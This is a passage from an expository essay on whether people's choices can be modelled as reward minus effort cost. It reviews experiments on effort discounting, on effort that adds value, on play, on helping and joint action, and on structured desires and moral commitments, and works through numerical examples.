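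Some multiplicative formulas allow negative values. *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, 2025) proposes one that, without its term for the value that effort can add, is R × (1 − kEˢ), which is negative when kEˢ is above 1. But if the multiplier is −0.2, a reward of 10 is worth −2 and a reward of 100 is worth −20, so a larger reward makes the task less attractive. No fixed multiplier, positive or negative, can explain why somebody would turn down a climb for $1 and accept the same climb for $100.

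The argument assumes that doing nothing is worth zero. If sitting still is worth 2 to her, a multiplier of 0.7 explains both choices, because climbing for $1 is worth 0.7 and climbing for $100 is worth 70. But then the 2 she gives up by climbing is a cost of acting, and comparing it with the discounted reward is the same as subtracting it.

People do seem to refuse work that pays too little. Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione (2022) ran two treadmill experiments with 46 adults, reported in *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions*. In the first, participants saw a cartoon runner on a route with changing speeds and slopes, and a payment of between one cent and five euros. They could accept the route or run an easy one for no money. After every 18 decisions, the experimenters drew one at random and the participant had to carry it out. People accepted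 more often when the pay was higher and the route easier. One person accepted no more than five of 108 offers, although someone who multiplied reward by a positive number, instead of subtracting cost, would prefer even a cent for a hard run to an easy run for nothing. Across both experiments, another 13 people accepted nearly everything, which either subtraction or multiplication could explain.

Evidence on how hard people choose to work also favours subtraction. If somebody multiplied the expected reward by a factor for effort, and failure was worth nothing, a larger reward would raise the value of every level of effort by the same percentage, so the best level would stay the same. In the two studies in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected more reward and thought their effort would make more difference. The expected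 value of control theory predicts this, although better performance could also mean that people choose their level of effort less randomly when more is at stake.

### How cost grows with effort

Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, asked 23 people to choose between pairs of payments that required them to squeeze a handle for 12 seconds. The required force varied with each person's strength, but the duration was fixed, so a harder squeeze didn't mean a longer wait. They had to perform the squeeze on a random 30% of trials. In a separate session, the same people chose between payments with delays of up to 75 weeks.

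The sigmoid formula correctly predicted 84.0% of choices about effort, and the hyperbolic formula 76.6%. Both predicted about 71% of choices about delay, but the hyperbolic formula was better once the comparison allowed for the sigmoid's extra parameter. People hardly minded a little more force when the squeeze was gentle but minded it much more when the squeeze was hard, whereas an extra week mattered most when the delay was short. How much people minded effort showed no relation to how much they minded waiting.

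These results provide little evidence about whether people subtract cost from reward. The parabolic and power formulas, which subtract, also did much better than the hyperbolic one, and Klein-Flügge and colleagues leave open whether people subtract or multiply. Their participants always chose between two paid options and couldn't refuse both.

An earlier experiment by Hartmann, Hager, Tobler and Kaiser also supports a cost that rises faster at higher effort. The parabolic formula fitted best for 18 of 24 people, the linear for five and the hyperbolic for one, according to *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* (Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski, 2017). But the shape probably depends on the task. When people spread their effort over a series of steps, in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, the hyperbolic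 formula fitted better than the sigmoid.

The shape also depends on how researchers measure effort. Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, had 20 people reach against a resisting robot arm and calculated their energy use from their breath. The participants then chose between five minutes of easy reaching and a gamble that led to either five minutes of harder reaching or sitting quietly. On average, they treated using twice the energy as about twice as bad, though some gave extra energy more weight than this and others less. An additive formula fit the choices of 17 of the 20 better than a hyperbolic one. However, the experiment had no varying reward from which people could subtract the effort.

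### How the cost changes with the reward

To find out whether people subtract effort from reward, researchers have to vary the two separately. Białaszek and colleagues did this with 114 adults, who chose on paper between a payment for no work and a larger payment for squeezing a gripping device 30 to 150 times within half an hour. The larger payment was 80, 400 or 3,000 Polish zloty. Participants tried 20 squeezes beforehand, but the payments and the rest of the work were hypothetical. In another part of the study, the work was adding four-digit numbers.

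Of seven formulas, the power formula fitted people's choices best, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But the comparison again tests only the shape of the cost, not whether people subtract it from the reward, because Białaszek and colleagues fitted the parameters k and s separately for each payment. For a single payment, subtracting 32 from 80 zloty gives the same result as multiplying 80 by 0.6.

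The differences between payments are more useful. From the curves that Białaszek and colleagues fitted to the median answers, we can work out what each payment was worth after 150 squeezes. The table compares these values with what a fixed cost or a fixed multiplier would predict from the smallest payment:

| Payment for 150 squeezes (zloty) | Value from the fitted curve | Fixed cost of 32 | Fixed multiplier of 0.6 |
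|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 400 | 326 | 368 | 240 |
| 3,000 | 2,727 | 2,968 | 1,800 |

The real values lie between the two predictions. The same squeezes reduced the value of the payments by about 32, 74 and 273 zloty, so the loss grew with the payment, but much less than proportionally. Subtraction can explain this if each extra zloty adds less value as the amount rises. For example, if value grows with the amount to the power 0.4, subtracting a single cost of 0.95 predicts that the payments are worth 51, 319 and 2,719 zloty after the squeezes, which is close to all three real values. This is only suggestive, because two adjustable numbers can easily come close to three results, and people may treat imaginary squeezes differently from real ones.

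Klein-Flügge and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which 14 people chose between a fixed payment for no effort and a varying payment for a real squeeze. Effort reduced the value of the reward by a smaller percentage when the fixed payment was £2 than when it was 40 pence. Subtraction can explain this, but a fixed multiplier can't. But everybody did the 40-pence block first, so practice could account for some of the difference.

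The newest of these experiments can't distinguish between the two rules. Marcowski and colleagues asked 91 people to choose between money and a mug that required climbing between 45 and 270 stairs. In one version, participants first climbed 270 steps on a machine, saw the mug and knew that they would receive the result of one of their choices. More stairs made the mug less attractive when the climb was still to come. The researchers' formula, fitted to 70% of each person's choices, predicted the rest better than the established formulas did. But the mug was always worth 15 zloty, and with only one reward, multiplying, 15 × (1 − kEˢ), gives the same value as subtracting, 15 − 15kEˢ. The result therefore supports their account of how effort affects different people, but it doesn't favor multiplication over subtraction.

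### Do people judge reward and cost separately?

Subtraction is simplest if people judge the cost of an action without regard to its reward. Bioud and colleagues tested this by asking participants, after each decision, how much energy the route would take. Participants had already practised with feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Pay was unrelated to difficulty, yet participants rated the same route as more demanding when it paid more. The researchers had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people who focus on an attractive goal tend to overlook the work involved. The effect was small, with a regression coefficient of 2.4 across both experiments, compared with about 15 for the route's real energy cost.

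In their second experiment, Bioud and colleagues tested whether the effect arose because people believe that well-paid work is usually hard. They used a slot machine to draw the route and the payment separately, but the effect remained. It was also no stronger in people who believed that less effort brings less reward in life. Excitement didn't seem to explain it either, since rousing music had no effect on the ratings. Good feelings about the money were an unlikely cause too, because the threat of losing money raised the ratings as much as the chance of winning it.

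Bioud and colleagues propose instead that people confuse the effort a route requires with the effort they would be willing to make for the money. One version of their model mixes the two:

perceived cost = γ × real cost + (1 − γ) × highest cost worth accepting

Suppose γ is 0.9, a run has a real cost of 3 and it pays 10. If the only alternative is worth nothing, the highest cost worth accepting is also 10. The perceived cost is 2.7 + 1 = 3.7, so the run has a utility of 6.3 instead of 7. If it pays 4, the perceived cost is 3.1 and the utility is 0.9 instead of 1. In general,

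R − (0.9C + 0.1R) = 0.9(R − C)

The bias therefore shrinks every utility by 10% and never turns a worthwhile run into one that isn't. It affects softmax choices in the same way as raising κ by about 11%. An observer using only the runner's choices would still infer the right exchange rate between money and effort, but one who asked the runner how hard the route was would get a biased answer.

Bioud and colleagues worry that people may give up valuable goals because they overestimate the cost. This could happen in another version of their model, in which people plan extra effort to make sure of the reward. Their data didn't favour either version. Perceived cost predicted choices better than real cost did, but perceived cost in their models also included a tendency to overestimate the cost of easy routes and underestimate the cost of hard ones. That tendency, rather than the effect of the reward,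 may explain some of the improvement.

### How far would the wrong formula bias inferred values?

Suppose an observer assumes subtraction, but the woman he is watching actually multiplies by 0.7 whenever she has to climb the stairs. He learns that $10 with the climb is worth $7 to her without it, and concludes that the climb costs $3. He then finds out how much money without a climb she would accept instead of various objects at the top of the stairs, and adds $3 each time:

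| Money she would accept instead | Inferred reward | Actual reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | $3.70 | $1 | +270% |
| $3.50 | $6.50 | $5 | +30% |
| $7 | $10 | $10 | 0 |
| $14 | $17 | $20 | −15% |
| $70 | $73 | $100 | −27% |

The errors are small for rewards near the one he used to measure the cost and grow for rewards further from it. He still puts the objects at the top of the stairs in the right order. But if she also owns something worth $18 that needs no climb, he will rank it above the $20 object, which he values at only $17.

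A wrong assumption about how cost grows can cause larger errors. Suppose walking n steps costs a woman 0.05n², and an observer who has measured the cost of ten steps as 5 assumes that every step costs 0.5. If she walks 20 steps for a banana, he concludes that it is worth at least 10 to her, when it must be worth at least 20. If she refuses to walk four steps, he concludes that it is worth less than 2, when it must be worth less than 0.8. He could avoid most of this error by measuring the cost at distances close to those in the choices he wants to interpret.

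Inferences that only rank two rewards are much safer. In the infant experiments, the circle jumped a barrier for the triangle but wouldn't jump the same barrier for the square. An observer can conclude that the circle values the triangle more, whether the circle subtracts cost from reward or divides reward by time or by cost, as long as a greater reward makes the same jump more attractive.

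## What if the effort is part of the reward?

A woman spends two days climbing a mountain. She is cold and tired for most of the way, stands on the summit for ten minutes, and then has to climb down. If she chose by subtracting cost from reward, those ten minutes must be worth more to her than two days of hardship, yet she may not care much about standing on the summit. In a 1999 essay, the economist George Loewenstein called mountaineering a challenge for utility theory, because climbers describe much misery and little pleasure but still go back.

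Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, review evidence that effort is both costly and valued. People and animals usually learn to pick the easier of two tasks that pay the same. Yet they sometimes value a thing more because they worked for it, and sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. The review describes two ways to add this to a model of choice. If E is the amount of effort, they amount to

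- U = R × (1 + wE) − C, if effort makes the outcome more valuable
- U = R + A − C, if the action is rewarding in itself

Here w is how much each unit of effort adds to the value of the outcome, and A is the reward of the action. Under the first formula, a banana is no longer worth the same to someone who walked for it as to someone who got it without effort. Effort adds value in this formula only if the person gets the outcome, whereas under the second a climber finds the climb rewarding even if she never reaches the top. Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence for the first than for the second, and call the reports from mountaineers anecdotal.

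### Why effort might add value

The review sorts the explanations by what gains value and when. These are the main ones:

| Effect | What happens | What gains value | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort justification | People persuade themselves that something they worked hard for must be good | The outcome | Afterwards |
| IKEA effect | People pay more for things they built themselves | The outcome | Afterwards |
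| Contrast | A reward seems better to someone who is tired from working for it | The outcome | Afterwards |
| Martyrdom effect | People give more to charity when raising the money takes effort | Both | Beforehand |
| Learned industriousness | Effort has led to rewards so often that it becomes rewarding | The effort | Before and during |
| Flow | People enjoy being absorbed in a demanding task | The effort | During |

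In the classic experiment on effort justification, from 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. A third of them first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a third read milder words, and a third read nothing. All of them then listened to the same dull recording of the group. On a scale from 0 to 135, the women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion at 97.6 on average, compared with 81.8 for those who had read milder words and 80.2 for those who had read nothing. The reading was embarrassing rather than strenuous, so the effect may apply to costs in general.

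Self-justification can't be the whole explanation. Rats, pigeons, starlings and locusts also seem to value food more after working harder for it. Inzlicht and colleagues doubt that locusts justify their past efforts to themselves. Contrast is a simpler explanation for these animals.

A wish to feel competent may explain the IKEA effect. In a 2012 article, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had people assemble a plain IKEA storage box. Those who finished it bid $1.46 on average to keep it, while those who had to stop two steps short bid $0.59. An unfinished box is less useful, but finishing it would have taken very little time. In later experiments, the researchers found that building something made people feel competent, and that this feeling helped explain the higher prices.

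Learned industriousness predicts that people will seek out new effort after the rewards have stopped, so it needs a different kind of test. In 2022, Georgia Clay and colleagues reported experiments with 121 people in a laboratory and 1,457 online. Participants whose pay for a memory task had depended on their effort later chose harder maths problems, although they knew these paid nothing.

Sometimes people seem to treat effort only as evidence of quality. *From inherent value to incentive value* (Kim and Labroo, 2011) reports five studies of effort that serves no purpose. The effort made people like an outcome more when they were thinking about how good it was, and less when they were thinking about how easily they could get it. The original formula can accommodate this, since the effort just raises the reward people expect.

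### Before the climb and after it

If effort adds value only afterwards, and the climber doesn't foresee this, an observer can still infer from her decision to set out that she expected the summit to be worth the climb. But the observer could misjudge how much she valued the summit if he relied on how much money she would take for a stone she brought back.

In Marcowski and colleagues' experiment with the mug and the stairs, some participants chose before a climb. Others were told that they already owned the mug because they had climbed 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs for it, and they chose between keeping it and giving it up for money. After each choice, the computer raised or lowered the sum offered to find the amount that was as attractive as the mug.

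Everyone first made these choices about an imaginary mug and imaginary stairs. Two to three weeks later, some repeated the imaginary version and others did the real one, which began with 270 steps on a machine. The table shows how the number of stairs affected people's willingness to choose the mug, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative slope means more stairs made them less willing.

| | Effort still to come | Effort already spent |
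|---|---|---|
| Imaginary | −0.35 (−0.44 to −0.27) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Real | −0.19 (−0.31 to −0.08) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |

In the real version, anticipated effort lowered the value of the mug and spent effort raised it. The second result is less secure because its interval almost reaches zero. All participants had climbed the same 270 steps before they knew what the steps were for, so the researchers varied what people heard about their past effort, not the effort itself. Marcowski and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also did not preregister the study.

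Their model gives effort a positive and a negative effect at the same time:

value = R × [1 + ω × aEˢ − (1 − ω) × bEᵗ]

E is the effort as a share of the maximum, here 270 stairs. The numbers a and b set the strength of the two effects, and s and t set how quickly each grows. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. For example, let a = 1.2, s = 1, b = 1.6 and t = 2, and let the mug be worth 15 zloty without any stairs:

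| Stairs | Value with ω = 0.5 | Value with ω = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 90 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| 180 | 15.7 | 21.3 |
| 270 | 12.0 | 22.5 |

The person with the lower weight likes a short climb and dislikes a long one, while the other values the mug more with every extra stair. With other settings, the value only falls as the climb gets longer, or falls and then rises.

People in the same situation differed in whether the fitted value rose or fell. When the effort was still to come, the value fell throughout in 41% of cases and rose throughout in 8%. When the effort was in the past, these figures were 25% and 16%. In the remaining cases, about half of the total, the curve changed direction. The average weight ω was 0.11 higher for past effort (interval 0.01 to 0.21).

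On choices left out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of those about future effort and 71.1% of those about past effort. The next-best models predicted 67.4% and 67.1%. But the left-out choices involved the same five numbers of stairs, and a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit many different patterns at five points. Some of the curves that change direction may therefore reflect noisy choices. The model also can't distinguish enjoying the exertion from valuing what comes with it, such as better health. Marcowski and colleagues leave that question to later work.

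### Needless costs in play

Children often make things harder for themselves for no obvious benefit. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested this with 38 four- and five-year-olds. In one room, a box of stickers lay in the middle of a spiral of dots on the floor. In another, some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and others hung on the wall, most of them hard to reach. In one of the rooms, the experimenter asked each child to help by fetching the object, and in the other, to play a game of getting it.

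When helping, 31 of the 38 children (82%) took the easy way, but when playing, 25 (66%) did something harder, such as following the spiral or jumping for a pencil. The contrast was sharpest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 children made needless effort in play and none of 19 did when helping. With the pencils, 13 of 19 did so in play and 7 of 19 when helping, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

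The children at play were still efficient in a sense. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who didn't run straight to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, at one point putting the stickers back to do another lap. Chu and Schulz call such actions "conditionally efficient" because the children made up a constraint and then met it with little wasted effort.

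Suppose the stickers are worth 3 to a child, the straight path costs 0.5 and the spiral costs 2. The utilities are 2.5 and 1, so under U = R − C she should go straight. If she walks the spiral, she must get at least 1.5 in extra reward from walking it or from having completed it. An observer who saw only the spiral walk, and didn't know she was playing, would think she wanted the stickers a lot.

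In further experiments, Chu and Schulz found that children at play also took on needless costs when searching for something. Adults do similar things. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight invented many different goals during free play and took costly actions to reach them, although nobody rewarded them for it. MIT School of Science's *What’s the point of play?* describes a study in which adults had to click on circles. Some clicked line by line, while others made patterns, and those who took longest reported the most fun. They all got the same pay, so the extra time earned them nothing. (It could be that people who were already enjoying themselves took longer.)

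*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even a foolish goal is valuable because it gives people something definite to plan for and test ideas against. The ideas they come up with may then be useful elsewhere. This could explain why humans came to enjoy play, but a child on the spiral needn't be thinking about later benefits. To predict what she does next, an observer needs to know the goal she has invented.

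### When the movement seems to be the goal

Observers seem to take this kind of behaviour into account. In another of Chu and Schulz's experiments, 24 children aged three to six heard three stories, each about two characters with the same task. One character did the task efficiently and the other did it inefficiently, for example by hopping in a spiral to fetch a key. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character in all three stories and 9 chose it in two. But the children had to choose one of the two characters, and the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching.

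Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, studied how adults explain movements that achieve nothing. In their first experiment, an animated character called Tim repeatedly jumped and slid, first left and then right. For 26 people, the scene included coloured balls and boxes so that Tim seemed to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said he intended to do so. Another 102 people saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 (49%) said Tim just intended to make the movements. About a third gave him a goal beyond the movements, such as trying to see over something.

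These answers were consistent with what people expected to happen next. Of the people who thought the movements were the goal, 36 of 43 (84%) expected the pattern to continue, compared with 15 of the 26 (58%) who saw the same video but named an outside goal.

Two more experiments showed when people give this explanation. In one, 14 of 30 people said Tim intended the movements when he moved by himself, but none of 30 did when he was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path. In the other, he held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. None of 30 people thought hopping was the goal when he only hopped towards the box, but 10 of 30 did when he also hopped back. Further hops there and back raised the number only to 12 and then 13, so people were probably responding to the inefficiency, not the amount of hopping.

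### What is the summit worth to a climber?

In reply to the evidence that people value effort, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues can point out that their theory already allows for rewarding actions and costly outcomes. Observers assume by default that an action is costly and its outcome rewarding, but they consider these other possibilities when the default can't explain what they see.

Schachner and Carey's results support this as an account of how people interpret others, since nobody treated Tim's movements as his goal when he could have been sorting balls. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also mention an experiment by Gergely and others in which an actor lit up a toy by touching it with her head. Infants copied this more often when her hands had been free than when they had been occupied. The infants may have reasoned that someone who could easily have used her hands must have had a reason for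 using her head.

The reply works for dancing, where no outside goal explains the movements. It works less well for climbing, where the summit seems to explain them. Suppose the summit is worth 3 to the climber, the climbing itself is worth 9, and the climb costs 10. Her utility is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, so she goes. An observer who uses the default will conclude that the summit is worth more than 10 to her. He has no reason to look for another explanation, since she is taking an efficient route to an obvious goal.

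He may also rank her preferences wrongly. Suppose she skips a concert that is worth 5 to her because getting there would cost 3.5, which leaves a utility of only 1.5. He will think she values the summit more than the concert, although she would pick the concert if neither took any effort. The infant experiments avoid this problem because the circle jumped a barrier to reach the triangle but refused to jump the same barrier for the other target. Even if it enjoyed jumping, it would have enjoyed both jumps equally, so it must still value the triangle more.

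A cable car to the summit could help to correct the observer's mistake. The table compares three climbers, all of whom would climb if there were no lift:

| | Wants only the summit | Partly enjoys climbing | Enjoys climbing more than she minds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the summit | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward of climbing | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Cost of climbing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Utility of climbing** | **2** | **2** | **5** |
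| **Utility of a free lift** | **12** | **3** | **3** |
| Most she would pay for the lift | 10 | 1 | Nothing |

Only the third climber refuses a free lift. Under the default, with no reward for climbing and choice noise κ = 1, the odds against her refusal are about 22,000 to 1, however much the summit is worth. The observer should therefore conclude that she gets something from the climb itself.

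The first two climbers both take the free lift, so the observer can't tell from that choice which of them he has misjudged. He needs to find out the most each would pay for the lift, which is the cost of the climb minus the reward of climbing itself. If a climber would pay at most 1, her decision to climb shows only that the summit is worth at least 1 to her, not at least 10.

Offering a climber the cable car may also change how she feels about climbing. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people give more when a charity raises money through a five-mile run than through a picnic, but are less willing to join an effortful fundraiser when an easy alternative is obvious. The climber might feel that climbing is pointless once there is a cable car. If she takes it, we can't conclude that she got nothing from the climb before the cable car existed.

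Refusing the lift doesn't show that she values the effort itself. She might want the views, the exercise or her friends' admiration, or she might feel that a summit counts only if she has earned it. An observer could test the last possibility by seeing whether she still climbs when the final stretch of the path is closed. If the climb itself is worth 12 to her, she should still go, for a utility of 12 − 10 = 2. If her effort only makes the summit more valuable, she should stay at home, because she can't reach the summit and the climb would still cost her 10. To rule out the views or the admiration, the observer could check whether she also climbs in fog, or when nobody will hear about it.

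### When does the extra freedom explain too much?

An observer who could assign an action a different reward on each occasion could explain every choice, and the same is true of costs. The extreme case is Armstrong and Mindermann's agent, which gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does.

Schachner and Carey explain why a careful observer wouldn't go that far. Every movement fits some goal of making exactly that movement, but there are so many such goals that each has a very low prior probability. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 0.09 to Tim wanting to reach the box and 0.0001 to his wanting to follow one particular path. If he wanted to reach the box, he would go straight to it nine times out of ten, so if he does go straight there, the odds are 810 to 1 that the box is his goal. If he instead hops there and back along a path he would take only once in 10,000 times if he wanted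 to reach the box, the odds are 11 to 1 that following the path is his goal.

This protects the theory only if the observer sets the priors before he sees the movement. A reward for an action also has to carry over to other occasions, just as a banana keeps its reward when somebody moves it. If the third climber enjoys climbing, she should refuse the lift on similar mountains too, and take it if somebody pays her more than 2 to ride. If she does neither, the observer should give up his explanation rather than assume a different pleasure for each mountain. Marcowski and colleagues could test their model in a similar way by fitting it to choices about 175 stairs or fewer and using it to predict choices about 270.

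## Can norms, commitments and structured desires be written as rewards and costs?

A woman carries a banana up three flights of stairs to a neighbour with a broken leg. On the way she leaves another banana alone because it belongs to somebody else. She then walks home by her usual route, although a shorter one has just opened. A modeller could explain these choices with U = R − C by giving her a reward for her neighbour's comfort, a cost for stealing and a preference for the usual route. But each of these terms, like a reward for effort, has to predict something other than the choice it was added to explain.

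### Caring about somebody else

The simplest extension gives a helper a share of the other person's gain:

U = R − C + w × (the increase in the other person's utility)

The weight w is 0 for someone who doesn't care about the other person, 1 for someone who cares about him as much as about herself, and negative for someone who wants to hinder him.

Suppose the neighbour values a banana at 6, and fetching it on crutches would cost him 5. His utility would be 1 if he went himself and 6 if the woman brought it, so she can raise it by 5. Suppose also that the stairs cost her 2, she gets nothing else out of the trip, and w is 0.5. Her utility from helping is then 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, so she goes. Once his leg has healed, fetching a banana costs him only 1, so she can raise his utility by just 1. Her utility from helping would now be 0.5 × 1 − 2 = −1.5, so she lets him get his own. An observer who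 sees both choices can infer that w is between 0.4 and 2.

The observer can't measure w by itself, though. If everything matters twice as much to the neighbour as the observer thinks, half the weight explains the same choices. The equations can also have no solution when people care about each other. Suppose two friends would each have a utility of 2 without the other. If each adds half of the other's total, both end up with 4, since 4 = 2 + 0.5 × 4. But if each adds all of the other's total, U would have to equal 2 + U, which is impossible. The modeller can avoid this by keeping the weights below 1, or by counting only the part of the other's utility that doesn't come from caring.

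Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, define helping in much the same way, and tested whether young children understand it that way too. Twelve-month-olds watched one agent open a door so that another could take a shorter path to a strawberry. The helper then opened a door on either a short path or a longer one, with the same effort. The 24 infants looked for 17.8 seconds at the more useful help and 20.8 seconds at the less useful help, a difference too small to show that they expected the more useful help. Another 24 infants saw the helper remove an obstacle, and looked for 16.4 seconds when it had blocked the other agent's path and 15.9 seconds when it had blocked nothing. A third group did expect the agent who wanted the strawberry to take the direct path, so the infants probably understood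 its goal.

Three-year-olds identified the agent that had lowered the other's costs as the one who helped, but when they had to help somebody themselves, they didn't choose the obstacle whose removal would save the most effort. The extended formula therefore fits their judgments of help better than their own helping. It may not describe how infants understand help at all, although Woo and colleagues found that toddlers already prefer agents who help with harder tasks.

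### Doing it together

People also seem to value doing something with a partner, even when working alone would be more efficient. Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022), in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, had pairs of adults clear boxes from a large touchscreen by tapping them. On half of the trials, one partner chose whether to clear the boxes alone, for a point per box, or together. Working together meant clearing half of the boxes for half of the points, and both partners had to tap matching boxes within 200 milliseconds of each other. It would have earned her points as quickly as working alone only if it had taken half the time. It took slightly longer than working alone, yet she chose it 76% of the time on average.

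Two of the five experiments replaced the partner with the person's own other hand, which also had to tap in time for no extra points:

| Experiment | Less efficient option | How often people chose it | Time compared with the efficient option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partner | 76% | 14% longer |
| 2 | Two hands | 28% | 54% longer |
| 3 | Partner, with a target score | 75% | 17% shorter |
| 4 | Partner, with five seconds a trial | 86% | 91% longer per tap |
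| 5 | Two hands, with five seconds a trial | 35% | 157% longer per tap |

People avoided coordinating their own hands but chose to coordinate with a partner. Using two hands slowed them down more than working with a partner did in the matching experiment, which could explain some of the difference. It can't easily explain all of it, because people usually chose a partner in the fourth experiment, even though this nearly doubled the time per tap, and usually avoided using two hands in the second, where the delay was smaller.

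Curioni and colleagues add two terms to the formula, a reward for acting together and a cost of coordinating:

U = R + R(joint) − C − C(joint)

The choices show only that R(joint) was large enough to outweigh the lost points and the trouble of coordinating. It could include enjoyment, a wish to look cooperative, or concern for a partner who would otherwise have had nothing to do. The points may not have been worth much, since people's pay didn't depend on their score in at least the first three experiments. The fourth experiment also raises doubt about whether people were weighing rewards against costs. On some trials the partners had to tap within 60 milliseconds of each other instead of 120, which slowed them down, but people chose to work together just as often. Either R(joint) was much larger than the extra cost, or they were following a rule to cooperate whenever they could. Curioni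 and colleagues think such a rule unlikely but can't exclude it.

In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) tested whether infants expect others to choose as people did in those experiments. They ran three studies with 24 fourteen-month-olds each. Two animated agents had to push blocks out of the way to reach an apple each. When each agent had its own block, infants looked longer if the agents took a route that needed three pushes each (10.3 seconds) than if they took one that needed a single push (8.1 seconds). In the next study, the three-push route had one large block that the agents moved together. Infants now looked longer when the agents worked separately on the easy route (7.5 seconds) than when they took the shared one (6.0 seconds). If an apple is worth 5 and a push costs 1, the easy route has a utility of 4 for each agent and the shared route only 2, so infants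 who use the formula must be adding more than 2 for working together.

If infants add a fixed reward, they should still expect the agents to take the easier of two shared routes. In the third study, both routes had a shared block, and infants looked about equally long whether it took three pushes or two (7.5 and 8.1 seconds). Vizmathy and colleagues point out that infants may not have noticed a difference of one push. The scenes also differed in the number and size of the blocks. More pushes could have held infants' attention in the first study and more blocks in the second, but neither explanation fits both studies, so a sceptic would need both.

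### Coffee with sugar

Desires for things can also depend on one another. Jara-Ettinger mentions people who like coffee with sugar but neither alone, who like coffee and milk separately but not together, who enjoy coffee only after eating something, or who like it more in the morning.

Suppose a woman values coffee with sugar at 4 and either one alone at 0, and that visiting the coffee counter and visiting the sugar table each cost her 1. She visits both, for a utility of 4 − 2 = 2. An observer who assigns a separate reward to each place might infer 2 for the counter and 2 for the table, which explains both visits. When the café runs out of sugar, he expects her to get coffee anyway, for a utility of 2 − 1 = 1. But she stays in her seat, because black coffee would give her a utility of 0 − 1 = −1.

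The formula can represent her taste if a state includes everything she has in her cup. The state with both coffee and sugar then has a reward of 4, and the others have 0. But a café with ten ingredients has 1,024 possible combinations, and the observer would need a reward for each. Even if he knew most of these rewards, he couldn't work out the rest unless he also knew how her tastes for different ingredients depend on each other.

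*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) builds complicated desires out of simple goals using And, Or and Then. For example, a person might want coffee and milk, or else tea, and then a scone. She can satisfy this desire in three ways, since she can get the coffee and milk in either order. Each way's utility is the reward for satisfying the whole desire minus the total cost of its steps, and a softmax rule picks among them. Because the reward is attached to the desire instead of a place, an observer who knows the desire can predict what she will do in a new café by working out the new costs. The observer also won't expect her to go back for more scones once she has had one.

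In a test of the model, 33 adults looked at 19 maps of an agent's trips to up to three places on one or two days, and rated how likely the agent was to have each of three desires. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92. In one map, the agent went to place A and then place C, which were equally close to its starting point. An agent that wanted to visit both in any order would start with A half the time, while one that wanted to visit A first would always do so. If the two desires were equally plausible beforehand, this trip makes the odds 2 to 1 that the order mattered, and the same trip the next day makes them 4 to 1. Participants were also more confident about the order after the second day.

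A rival model that left out how an agent chooses among the ways of satisfying its desire did worse, with a correlation of 0.80. But the rival also used And, Or and Then, so the comparison doesn't test whether structured desires do better than a single number per place. Participants also rated only the three desires that the main model ranked as most plausible. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues expect that people use other words too, such as If and Not. Each new word increases the risk of overfitting, as extra subgoals do, although the model limits this risk by favouring short descriptions.

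### Is a moral rule a cost?

Two women are at the same bus stop, but only one gets on the bus, because she has promised to meet a friend. A reward that depends only on where they are can't explain this difference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the wish to keep a promise as an example of what ordinary reward functions can't easily express. The usual remedy is to make the promise part of the state, so that the modeller can assign a cost to breaking it. But people who keep promises may not think of them as something to trade off against other rewards.

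In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel sick acts from sympathy. If hearing about it leaves her no worse off, but she tries to stop the torture because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. The formula can represent sympathy with the weight w. Commitment is harder to represent because it can lead people to choose something they know will make them worse off.

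Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large one. A complains that this was unfair and says he would have taken the small apple himself. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. B would be right if A had wanted the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing B eat the large one. A's complaint makes sense if he wanted the large apple but thought it would be wrong to take it.

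A modeller can reply that reward, as defined here, is whatever value A places on an outcome, and need not be pleasure or benefit to him. If A values fairness more than the difference between the apples, he takes the small one. The model then predicts his choice, but an observer can no longer tell from that choice which apple he would enjoy more, and might buy him a small one as a treat.

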